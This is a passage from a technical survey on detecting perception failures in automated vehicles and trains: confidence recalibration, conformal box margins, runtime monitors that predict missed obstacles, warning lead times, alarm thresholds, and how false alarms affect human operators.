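In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, the curves per class removed 43% of the error on disturbed camera data and 69% on disturbed lidar data. The remaining error was two and a half to four times the error on normal data, so corrected scores are less reliable in the conditions where an alarm is most likely to be needed. The paper says that disturbed data bring the corrected scores back close to the raw ones, but its figures support this for the single curve on camera data, not for the curves per class.

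The last row of the table shows the paper's own remedy, which compares the network's internal description of each object with those of correctly detected training objects and lowers the confidence score when the object is unfamiliar. It improves the results in the table very little. It helped more in a test on scenes from Singapore after training and calibration on scenes from Boston, reducing the ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%. The comparison takes 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, or 0.6 with a simpler model that works almost as well.

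Recalibration guarantees only a good fit to the images used for it. The plain curves also leave the ranking within a class almost unchanged. If a shadow and a pedestrian are both labelled "pedestrian" and the shadow scores higher, it will not score below the pedestrian afterwards. The detectors' accuracy therefore changed by at most 0.01 points with these curves. The familiarity correction can change the ranking, but it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

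### A margin with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each edge of a box and guarantees how often the true edge lies inside it. Engineers again start with labelled images that the detector has not trained on. They measure how far each predicted edge is from the true one and sort these errors from smallest to largest. With n errors and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

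Suppose there are 999 errors for the left edge and α is 0.025. Since 1,000 × 0.975 = 975, the margin is the 975th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, the true left edge of a new object will lie within 12 pixels of the predicted one at least 97.5% of the time. Each of the box's four edges may fail up to 2.5% of the time, so all four margins hold at least 90% of the time. Calculating the margins requires no further passes through the network. An alarm system can use them to widen the box around a person near the railway, and should assume the person might be standing on the track if the widened box touches the rails.

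A fixed margin of 12 pixels makes little difference for a nearby lorry but is very large for a pedestrian 20 pixels high. Ries and colleagues therefore divided every error by σ, the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, before sorting, and multiplied the resulting margin by σ for each new object. The margin is then wider when the network is less certain. On three driving data sets, the overlap between the widened box and the true box rose from 75% to 80% (KITTI), from 43% to 46% (BDD) and from 45% to 51% (CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes). The guarantee in these tests was weak, since a failure rate of 10% per edge ensures only that all four margins hold for at least 60% of boxes. In practice, they held for 70 to 75%.

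A stronger guarantee requires bigger boxes. In a test on KITTI of a variant that also allowed for doubt about the class, halving the failure rate per edge raised the share of boxes covered from 76% to 88% but reduced the overlap from 77% to 70%.

The guarantee is an average over all objects. In a set of 900 cars and 100 pedestrians, margins that hold for 94% of the cars but only 54% of the pedestrians still hold for 90% of all objects. Engineers can calculate separate margins for pedestrians, but stable margins need about 1,000 labelled examples per class.

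It also holds only while the objects met in operation resemble those used to calculate the margins. The CODA figures do not test this, because Ries and colleagues calculated the margins from CODA images, though they had trained that detector on other data.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied a related method to the score cut-off instead of the box, and tested it when conditions changed. They used images taken on clear days to calculate a cut-off that should leave at most 20% of objects undetected on average. With the same cut-off at night, 28 to 36% went undetected. New cut-offs calculated from night images restored the 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Switching cut-offs also requires the car to recognise which conditions it is in, and the programs they tried for estimating the weather from camera images could not reliably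 pick out fog.

### Disagreement between frames and between sensors

A detector can be confident in every image and still label the same object differently from one image to the next. For example, over ten frames it might label an object "vehicle" six times and "other" four times, always with a score of 0.8. The object has not changed, so at most six of the ten labels can be right, and 0.8 is too high a score for this object even if the detector is well calibrated on average. The tracker can measure this kind of doubt just by counting how often the label changes over the last second or two.

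At Tempe, a rule that responded to two label changes within two seconds would have triggered 4.2 seconds before the impact, leaving the operator about two seconds before full braking had to begin. The first of those changes was a disagreement between sensors, because the label "vehicle" came from the radar and the label "other" from the lidar. On the lidar labels alone, the rule would have triggered about 3.8 seconds before the impact. Nobody knows how often the rule would also have triggered for harmless objects, so nobody can say whether it would have made a usable alarm.

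A track that appears and vanishes is another sign of doubt. The tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame, and if the detector finds nothing there, the program records a gap. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van also causes a gap, so the program should discount gaps where something blocks the view. At ten frames a second, counting gaps over five frames takes half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

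Comparing sensors requires no such wait. To compare a camera with a lidar, the program projects the laser points into the camera image. A cluster of points on the road with no box around it suggests that the camera's detector has missed something. A box with no points inside could be a reflection or a picture on a poster. The object may also be too far away for the lidar, as happened beyond 90 metres in the Dutch trial. Disagreement is normal at such distances, so the comparison is useful only within the range of both sensors.

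*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes several versions of this idea. Ramanagopal and colleagues calculated where an object seen by one of two cameras should appear in the other's image, and treated its absence there as a possible missed detection. Zhou and colleagues used lidar to find the edges of the road and compared them with the outline a program produced from camera images. Rahman and colleagues give no error rates for these checks, so there is less evidence for them than for ensembles or recalibration.

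Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than it appears, because sensors can fail together. Heavy fog impairs both cameras and lidar, and detectors trained on the same kinds of object may both fail on the same unfamiliar one. If neither detector reports an object in any frame, the sensors show no disagreement about it.

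## Predicting missed obstacles before they matter

Confidence scores, box margins and label changes describe objects that a detector has reported at least once. A pedestrian the detector misses completely has no score, box or label, so none of these measures can trigger an alarm.

Lowering the score cut-off can reduce missed obstacles, because the detector then reports more low-confidence detections. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) examined this for a traffic sign detector. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in clear weather, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Getting back to 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every candidate the detector produced, however low its score.

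They also found that when the detector missed a sign, its internal layers had usually still reacted to that part of the image. They trained a second network to distinguish these traces from reactions to other things. When it caught 80% of the missed signs that had left a trace, 90% of its alarms were correct in clear weather, 89% in rain and 77% in fog. A network that instead examined the detector's rejected candidates was right only 49% of the time in clear weather.

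### Training a monitor on the detector's misses

A runtime monitor is a second program that watches the detector in operation and estimates whether it is failing. Many monitors read the detector's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce while processing an image. Each layer outputs a stack of grids, and each grid has high values where the layer has found a certain pattern, such as an edge in an early layer or part of a vehicle in a later one. The detector then reduces these grids to a short list of boxes. A half-hidden cyclist that produces only a weak reaction may be left off this list, but a monitor can still read that reaction in the activations.

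To train a monitor, engineers freeze the detector so that its activations no longer change. They then run it on labelled recordings, preferably ones it was not trained on, because a detector tends to miss fewer objects in its training recordings. A program compares the detections with the labelled objects and labels each frame 1 if any object has no matching detection, and 0 otherwise. The monitor, usually a small network, learns to predict this label from the activations. In operation, it needs no labelled objects. It outputs a number for each frame and raises the alarm if the number is above a chosen threshold.

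The label shows that the detector missed something, but not what or where. A monitor can therefore do fairly well by recognising scenes where the detector often misses things, such as crowded junctions, without picking up any trace of the missed object. Its warning may be enough to slow the car down, but it does not show an operator where to look.

Researchers compare monitors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose a monitor gives three failing frames scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound frames scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The failing frame has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. The curve plots the share of failing frames flagged against the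 share of sound frames flagged at every threshold. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it does not give the number of false alarms at the threshold a designer picks.

### Missed objects in lidar data

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor for CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in lidar data. They trained the monitor on 560 scenes from the nuScenes recordings, tuned it on 140 and tested it on another 150. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and is labelled twice a second. A frame counted as failing if a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car had no detection of the right class within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25%) contained such a miss. The detector did pick up some of the missed objects but put the box in the wrong place or gave it the wrong label, which also counts as a miss.

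TRIM reduces each activation grid to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 grids from two layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. It processes four frames covering 1.5 seconds because misses often develop gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist.

| Method | AUROC | Sound frames flagged at 95% recall |
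|---|---|---|
| Confidence, one frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Confidence, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance from the most similar sound training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Recall is the share of failing frames that the monitor flags. Using confidence alone, by treating a frame as suspect when its highest confidence score is low, does worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think this rule fails because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and with many objects at least one is likely to score high. A street with ten clearly detected cars and one missed cyclist therefore looks safer than an otherwise empty road with a single distant car. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.564, so a high top score is a weak sign of a miss.

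Using four frames instead of one improves the monitor only slightly, from about 69 of 100 pairs ordered correctly to about 70. The two monitors differ only in the number of frames, and their results varied little between training runs, but Yatbaz and colleagues did not measure how much the results would vary with a different set of scenes.

False alarms are the bigger problem, and they increase quickly with recall:

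| Failing frames caught by the best version | Sound frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At 95% recall, the alarm would be on for about three quarters of the time when the detector was missing nothing. At 99%, every version flagged more than 90% of the frames with no missed obstacles. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a lightweight addition to other evidence rather than as a standalone alarm. Computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond per frame on a powerful graphics card, and the decision takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

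### Missed objects in camera images

Monitors for camera detectors have mostly used the network's last layer. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) argues that this discards useful information, because detecting small or half-hidden objects depends on fine detail that earlier layers capture. Its monitor uses all four stages of the network that processes the image. Each stage produces grids of values, and the monitor averages each grid to a single number. It then converts the averages from each stage into a list, with all four lists the same length, and combines them with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each list.

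The tests paired the monitor with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on two sets of driving images. KITTI has 7,481 labelled images of urban driving, and BDD100K has 100,000 images from more varied weather and light. A frame counted as failing if a labelled vehicle or person had no sufficiently overlapping detection of the same class. The table gives the AUROC, followed in brackets by the share of failing frames that the monitor did not flag at its chosen threshold.

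| Data and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 (18.1%) | 0.891 (6.0%) | 0.912 (21.0%) |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 (31.3%) | 0.793 (19.9%) | 0.842 (19.9%) |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 (41.9%) | 0.774 (33.3%) | 0.805 (13.2%) |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 (16.5%) | 0.697 (4.2%) | 0.716 (3.1%) |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but on BDD100K it beats confidence scores by at most 0.015. Confidence scores do much better here than in the lidar test, probably because this baseline is a classifier trained on the scores rather than a rule based on the highest score.

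A higher AUROC does not guarantee fewer missed failures either. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of failing frames, compared with 6% for the last layer alone. The 3.1% in the bottom row is hard to judge because Keser and Knoll give no false-alarm rate for it, and a monitor can achieve a low miss rate by flagging nearly everything.

The LFA paper traces some of the monitor's false alarms to objects that the annotators had failed to label, and suggests that the monitor was detecting real gaps in perception. That is doubtful, because the detector had found the unlabelled objects in both of the paper's examples, so there was no miss to warn about. Missing labels can, however, mislead the monitor during training. If the annotators and the detector both miss a pedestrian, the monitor learns to treat that frame as having no missed objects.

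The most useful layers vary across detectors and datasets. LFA gave the most weight to the second of the four stages on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, with almost none on the earliest stage in either case. In the lidar test, the early and middle layers worked best, and adding a later one reduced the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. A designer therefore has to repeat this comparison for each detector and each type of recording.

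A monitor may also stop working in unfamiliar conditions, when the detector most needs monitoring. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) describes monitors trained to flag frames in which a camera detector was inaccurate. In all four comparisons, the AUROC fell when the detector and its monitor were moved to a different data set. In one case it fell from 0.902 to 0.856, but in another it fell from 0.795 to 0.587, not much better than guessing.

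One possible remedy is to compare the detector with a model that has much broader training. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this with DINO, a general-purpose image model. The monitor converts the detector's activations and DINO's description of the image into two lists of 64 numbers each. It treats each list as a direction in space and measures the angle between the two. Training makes this angle small when the detector has found every person in the image. Two unrelated directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an image unfamiliar to either network should produce a large angle, and therefore a warning, by default.

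This monitor had an AUROC of 0.929 on everyday photographs and averaged 0.803 on six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and bad weather. Three methods that only detect unfamiliar images scored 0.525 to 0.543 on the everyday photographs, close to chance, because detectors miss many people in familiar scenes. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test their monitor on driving recordings. The monitor has to run a second large network alongside the detector, and they have not measured the delay this adds.

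### How many seconds ahead

All these figures are for misses in the current frame. An operator needs a warning before the miss matters, so Yatbaz and colleagues also trained TRIM to predict whether a later frame would be failing. The three-layer version they used has an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame.

| Look-ahead | AUROC | Sound frames flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 0.692 | 82.7% |
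| 0.5 s | 0.697 | 79.9% |
| 1.0 s | 0.690 | 80.3% |
| 1.5 s | 0.687 | 82.2% |
| 2.5 s | 0.668 | 87.1% |

The monitor appears to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it recognises current ones, but Yatbaz and colleagues caution that persistent errors may account for part of this. If the detector misses a cyclist for three seconds, a monitor that recognises the miss at the start will also be right about the frame half a second later, without predicting anything. A test of prediction would use only frames in which the detector has not yet missed anything, and measure whether the monitor flags those just before a miss begins. Yatbaz and colleagues leave that test to future work, so 2.5 seconds cannot yet be treated as a warning time.

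Even a real warning of 2.5 seconds would be short. A car at 100 km/h crosses the 50-metre corridor in 1.8 seconds. If the detector first missed a stationary object at the far end of the corridor, an alarm 2.5 seconds earlier would sound 4.3 seconds before the car reached the object. This lead time is less than the shortest time budget recommended for Level 3 drivers. At 50 km/h, the lead time would be 6.1 seconds.

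Earlier studies reported longer or more reliable warnings, but in simulation. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which monitors networks that steer a car along its lane using camera images. SelfOracle compresses each image and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on images from normal driving, it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and a large error raises the alarm. In simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road more than four seconds in advance.

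The introduction to that study pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results show about 5%. At the stricter 1% setting, SelfOracle caught 56% of failures. Its predictions were hardly worse six seconds ahead, which surprised Stocco, Weiss and colleagues. They warn that this may be partly because the disturbances on the test tracks increase smoothly by design.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, replaced the rebuilt image with attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the steering. They reported that unusual maps predicted 98% of simulated failures up to three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues later compared both systems with dropout and ensembles on 265 simulated failures. Their results, averaged over three sets of tests, show how the predictions weaken with time:

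| Method | Caught 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |

The ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms one or two seconds ahead. Smaller ensembles were less precise. In the tests with the most extreme weather, only 42% of the alarms from the ensemble of five were correct.

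These results are much better than TRIM's, but lane-keeping in a simulator is an easier problem. Most of the simulated failures came from weather that changed the whole image, and the networks had been trained only in sunshine. A missed cyclist takes up a small part of a scene that may otherwise look normal. One of the three sets of tests is closer to this situation, because the weather was sunny and the failures came from a badly trained network. In those tests, SelfOracle caught only 57% of failures on average, compared with 95% in extreme weather. The ensemble of 50 still caught 93%, so methods that examine the driving network work better when the image looks ordinary.

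Lane-keeping failures also tend to build up gradually. A car that steers slightly wrong takes a while to drift off the road, so the monitor has time to collect evidence. But when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the detector may miss her from the first moment she is visible, and the earlier frames contain no trace of her.

False alarms were also easier to avoid, because Grewal and colleagues counted them on sunny laps, the conditions in which the networks had trained. An ordinary drive includes tunnels, low sun and wet roads. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate rose from about 5% on sunny laps to 12% in altered weather, even though the count left out the periods just before a failure.

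The three seconds in these tests were meant to give the simulated car enough time to avoid the failure at 30 mph, but many human drivers need most of that time just to make their first input.

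## Choosing the threshold: missed dangers against false alarms

The designer has to choose the monitor reading or confidence score at which the alarm sounds. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the trade-off for collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver more time, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because a sensor was wrong or the danger passes by itself.

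### A rule from two costs

Let p be the probability of a danger that needs human action. If the alarm sounds, there is a chance of 1 − p that it is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p·C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p·C_miss is larger than (1 − p)·C_false, which means

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed danger is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 1,000.

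C_miss is the harm that the alarm would have prevented, which is usually less than the total harm from the accident. If the operator can avert only half of the collisions even with a warning, C_miss is half the harm of a collision. It is close to zero for an alarm that comes too late to help, like the one at Tempe.

C_false includes the interruption and any response by the operator or the vehicle. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) points out that many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and that a needless stop holds up traffic and can damage the train. C_false is much lower for the horn, so under the rule a train should sound its horn at a lower probability of danger than it requires for emergency braking.

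A false alarm can also weaken the response to the next alarm. If each one lowers the chance that the operator acts on the next real danger by 1 in 1,000, C_false rises by 0.001 × C_miss. In the example above, this roughly doubles C_false and raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even if the interruption itself did no harm, the threshold could not go below 0.1%.

The cost rule works only with a real probability, and a monitor's output usually isn't one. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM, their lidar monitor, on a balanced mix of failing and non-failing frames, although failing frames are much rarer in the recordings. With the threshold at an output of 0.5, the best version flags 66% of failing frames and 37% of non-failing ones, which works out to a miss in only 24% of flagged frames. The designer therefore has to recalibrate the output before applying the cost rule.

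### How many alarms are justified

The share of alarms that are justified is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on how often the monitor catches a failure (recall, R), how often it flags a sound frame (F), and how common failures are (the base rate, b):

PPV = b·R / (b·R + (1 − b)·F)

At 95% recall, TRIM flags about 872 of the 918 failing frames in its test set and about 3,872 of the 5,101 sound ones, so only 18% of its flags are justified. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a road where one frame in 1,000 is failing, assuming the monitor works equally well there.

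| Failing frames caught | Sound frames flagged | PPV, 15.25% failing | PPV, 0.1% failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% | 0.21% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% | 0.14% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% | 0.13% |

On the test set, an alarm that flagged every frame would be right 15.25% of the time, and at 95% recall TRIM's flags are right only three percentage points more often. For half of the flags to be justified on the road, where failures are rare, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one sound frame in 1,000, and TRIM flags about 800 times as many.

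The rate of real danger is even lower than these base rates, because a missed parked car counts as a failure even if the vehicle would have passed it safely.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. It showed that even when a warning system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false because collisions are so rare. Control rooms have the same problem. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts that a West African air traffic system raised over 11 months for aircraft on conflicting courses. Experts judged 313 of them false.

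If a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and only these two errors are weighed, an alarm that is right 0.13% of the time is still worth sounding. This assumes that hundreds of false alarms do not slow the operator's response.

### Counting alarms instead of frames

At TRIM's two frames per second, an hour contains 7,200 frames. At 95% recall, the monitor would falsely flag about 4,600 of them. The operator would hear fewer alarms than that, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and the monitor tends to flag them together. If each flagged stretch lasted ten seconds, there would be about 230 false alarms an hour. Yatbaz and colleagues do not report how long the stretches last, so nobody can work out the true number from their figures.

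The share of justified frames can also differ greatly from the share of justified alarms. In a hypothetical hour of driving, one real danger triggers an alarm lasting 60 frames, and 20 harmless shadows each trigger an alarm lasting one frame. Three quarters of the flagged frames are justified, but only one of the 21 alarms is.

To count alarms, engineers run the system on continuous recordings and merge flagged frames separated by a short gap, for example two seconds, into a single alarm that starts at the first flagged frame. They divide the number of false alarms by the hours driven. A real danger counts as caught only if the alarm started early enough for the operator to act.

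Published false-alarm rates also depend on the unit used. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm meant to predict when the driving automation would disengage. Its false alarms were measured as a share of intervals or windows, not as a rate per hour. At one setting, it falsely flagged 5.3% of short intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows made up of them, because one falsely flagged interval makes the whole window count as falsely flagged.

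*Evidence of Absence* (2026) converts limits on the share of falsely flagged windows into false alarms per hour, for a warning system that uses sound to detect hazards hidden from the cameras. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour, so even the 1% limit produced almost one a minute. The estimate is rough, since the hazard-free recordings lasted just over six minutes and the figure of 58 comes from six alarms.

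The paper's method suits designers who cannot quantify the harm of a missed danger. They decide how many false alarms an operator can tolerate, then catch as many dangers as possible within that limit. For comparison, the baseline detector in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) falsely reported roadworks 12.3 times an hour, about once every five minutes.

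Tagiew proposes a measure for trains that also includes lead time. It plots the distance at which a system has detected a given share of obstacles against its false detections per hour. A designer can then read off how many metres of warning a stricter threshold removes. The published curves are hypothetical, and Tagiew asks developers for real data.

### What fewer false alarms cost in lead time

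Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. In the disengagement study, a stricter setting reduced falsely flagged windows from 10.0% to 2.3%, but the share of disengagements caught fell from 57% to 33%. Only 20% were caught at least one second ahead. Half of the successful alarms came a second or less before the event, which is too late for most drivers.

Another method is to sound the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. This removes brief errors, such as a reflection that lasts one frame. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), this method was the main reason false fire alarms fell from 52% to 4%. A fire alarm can usually wait another second, but a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that time.

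Requiring n frames at a rate of f frames per second delays the alarm by (n − 1)/f seconds. Four frames take 1.5 seconds at two frames per second and 0.3 seconds at ten. The faster rate shortens the delay but makes the check weaker, because frames a tenth of a second apart are so alike that they often contain the same error.

A related filter, hysteresis, switches the alarm on at one threshold and off at a lower one, so it does not flicker. *LSRE* (2025) used a filter of this type in 30 minutes of simulated normal driving and cut falsely flagged frames from 8.29% to 0.98%. The remaining frames add up to about 18 seconds of alarm. The recordings contained no dangerous events, so this test could not show how much later the filtered alarm would sound in a real emergency.

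Waiting for a fixed number of frames delays the alarm as much when the evidence is clear as when it is weak. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) instead treats the appearance of an object as a change at an unknown moment, and looks for the rule that detects it soonest within a given limit on false alarms. Such rules typically add up the evidence across frames and raise the alarm when the total passes a threshold. A pedestrian in plain view can pass it after a frame or two, while a faint shape takes longer.

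Monitors can also use earlier frames without reducing lead time, once those frames are available. Extending the history of TRIM's three-layer version from one frame to eight, which covers 3.5 seconds, reduced the share of sound frames flagged at 95% recall from 82.6% to 77.4%, a small improvement.

Designers can also restrict the alarm to a corridor along the vehicle's path, so that a doubtful shape on the pavement does not trigger it. This gives less warning of anything that enters from the side. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes about three seconds to get from the edge of an 11-metre-wide corridor to the side of a car two metres wide. If the corridor is five metres wide, they take one second. At Tempe, an alarm restricted to the car's own lane would have come too late for a full stop.

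This filter is more attractive on railways because the path is fixed, but it depends on accurate positions. Tagiew notes that a tree beside the line becomes a false obstacle if the system misplaces either the tree or the track, and that on a curve a small error in distance can determine whether a distant object appears to be on the line.

Requiring two monitors to agree sharply reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. Two monitors that each catch 90% of failures and flag 10% of sound frames would together catch 81% of failures and flag 1% of sound frames. But the alarm has to wait for the slower monitor, and it never sounds if one of them cannot detect that type of failure. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), one monitor compares objects with sensor data, and the other checks whether each object's history is consistent.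 When the researchers made every object appear farther away by a constant amount, the first monitor detected the errors that were large enough, and the second detected none. Requiring agreement would have missed this dangerous fault. Both monitors raised few false alarms in that test, so it would be better there to sound the alarm when either one responds.

The threshold can also vary with speed. A collision at 100 km/h involves four times the energy of one at 50 km/h. If C_miss rises in proportion, a threshold of 1% at the lower speed becomes about 0.25% at the higher one, and false alarms increase. Slowing down raises the threshold, reduces false alarms and gives the system time to confirm a doubtful detection. With five seconds allowed for the human, the Dutch train has only about half a second to spare at 20 km/h. At 15 km/h it has about four seconds, enough to check several more frames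 before alerting anyone.

### Obeying the alarm and relying on silence

Researchers distinguish compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means attending to something else while it is silent. A Level 3 driver who reads until the car issues a takeover request is relying on the alarm. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance (the cry-wolf effect), while misses reduce reliance.

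In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for faults. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that often went off when there was no fault, and one had an alarm that missed many faults. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms, 40 of which were for real faults.

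| Group | Average response time when a fault occurred and the alarm sounded |
|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 s |
| Alarm with many misses | 0.37 s |
| Alarm with many false alarms | 1.69 s |
| No alarm (same faults) | 0.91 s |

More than half of the alarms in the third group were justified, yet its members responded more slowly than people who had no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. They were probably slower because they checked the gauge first, which required some mental arithmetic. An operator who has to inspect a dark video image before believing an alarm may lose time in the same way.

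False alarms also reduced reliance. Even when the alarm was silent, the group with false alarms steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because its members kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm overall. The experiment had about eight people per group and used an abstract task, so it is better evidence for the pattern than for the size of the effect on the road.

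A more recent driving study found the reverse. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 drivers in a simulated automated car that recognised 93%, 80% or 60% of road events correctly. Drivers were 0.41 seconds slower to take over at the next event after the car missed an obstacle, and 0.14 seconds faster after a false alarm, though the second difference could be due to chance. They also trusted the car less when its errors were misses.

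The tasks may explain the disagreement. A driver can see at a glance that the road is clear, whereas the students had to calculate whether the gauge was in range. Missing an obstacle in the driver's own lane is also far more frightening than missing a fault on a gauge. But Chen and Liu's drivers met an event about once a minute, so their experiment cannot show what happens after weeks in which nearly every alarm is false.

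### False alarms with a visible cause

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished two kinds of false alarm that lower the PPV equally. In their study, 64 drivers steered a simulated car themselves, most of them with a collision warning. In two groups, 5 of the 17 alarms (29%) warned of a critical event. The remaining 12 came at random moments in one group, while in the other they had a visible cause, such as a vehicle drifting into the lane and out again.

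Drivers braked for 82% of the alarms with a visible cause and 35% of the random ones. Part of this difference comes from the events themselves, which made some drivers brake even without an alarm. Stronger evidence comes from the critical event that followed, when drivers who had heard alarms with a visible cause braked more often than any other group, including those whose system had always been accurate. Drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. Trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 for alarms with a visible cause, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for random alarms.

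This tolerance may not last with more alarms or over longer periods. The drivers heard 12 unnecessary alarms in 27 minutes, while in a field test that Lees and Lee cite, false alarms came about once every 220 miles. Extra braking also carries risks in traffic. Neither kind of alarm changed how drivers responded when a parked car pulled out suddenly in the final event.

Telling people the cause of an alarm may not work as well as letting them see it. DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden tested 49 people on a track in a car that seemed to drive itself. Some received a takeover request with no apparent reason, while others received one with the message "sensor malfunction". Both groups then spent more time watching the road and controls. After the unexplained request, the share of time rose from 35% to around 44%. The groups' trust did not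 differ significantly, but each person received only one such request, too few for a cry-wolf effect to develop. When the car later drifted into the oncoming lane without any warning, nobody took over both in time and safely, so the extra attention did not make up for the lack of an alarm.

Air traffic controllers spend years working with frequent false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in 497 conflict alerts at five centres. Although 47% were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them. They had often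 acted before the alert because they were already watching the aircraft on radar.

A remote operator who is already watching the right video might cope equally well. A Level 3 driver looking up from a book has not been watching the scene, and an operator switching between several vehicles may not have been either. To them, alarms from a monitor that flags a whole frame without locating the missed object will probably seem random. Such an alarm needs a higher C_false, and therefore a higher threshold, than one about a shape the operator can see on the road.

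## Working out the cause of the alarm

The system should work out what made recognition uncertain, because operators are less likely to treat an alarm as random if they can find the reason for it on the road. A high uncertainty value does not identify the cause, since a detector may report "pedestrian, 0.45" for someone standing in fog or someone half hidden behind a parked van. In fog, the vehicle needs to travel more slowly along the whole stretch of road, while the parked van requires the operator to watch one spot beside it.

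Dividing uncertainty into poor data and missing experience does little to identify the cause of an alarm, because fog, glare, distance and occlusion all count as poor data. Combining several measures of uncertainty may reveal more. Tian and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that different measures respond differently to different kinds of sensor degradation. Their aim was to combine colour and depth images more reliably, which does not require identifying the cause. To identify it, a system needs separate measurements of the sensor, the air, the object and the map.

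### Eight causes

| Cause | Measurement that identifies it | What the human should do |
|---|---|---|
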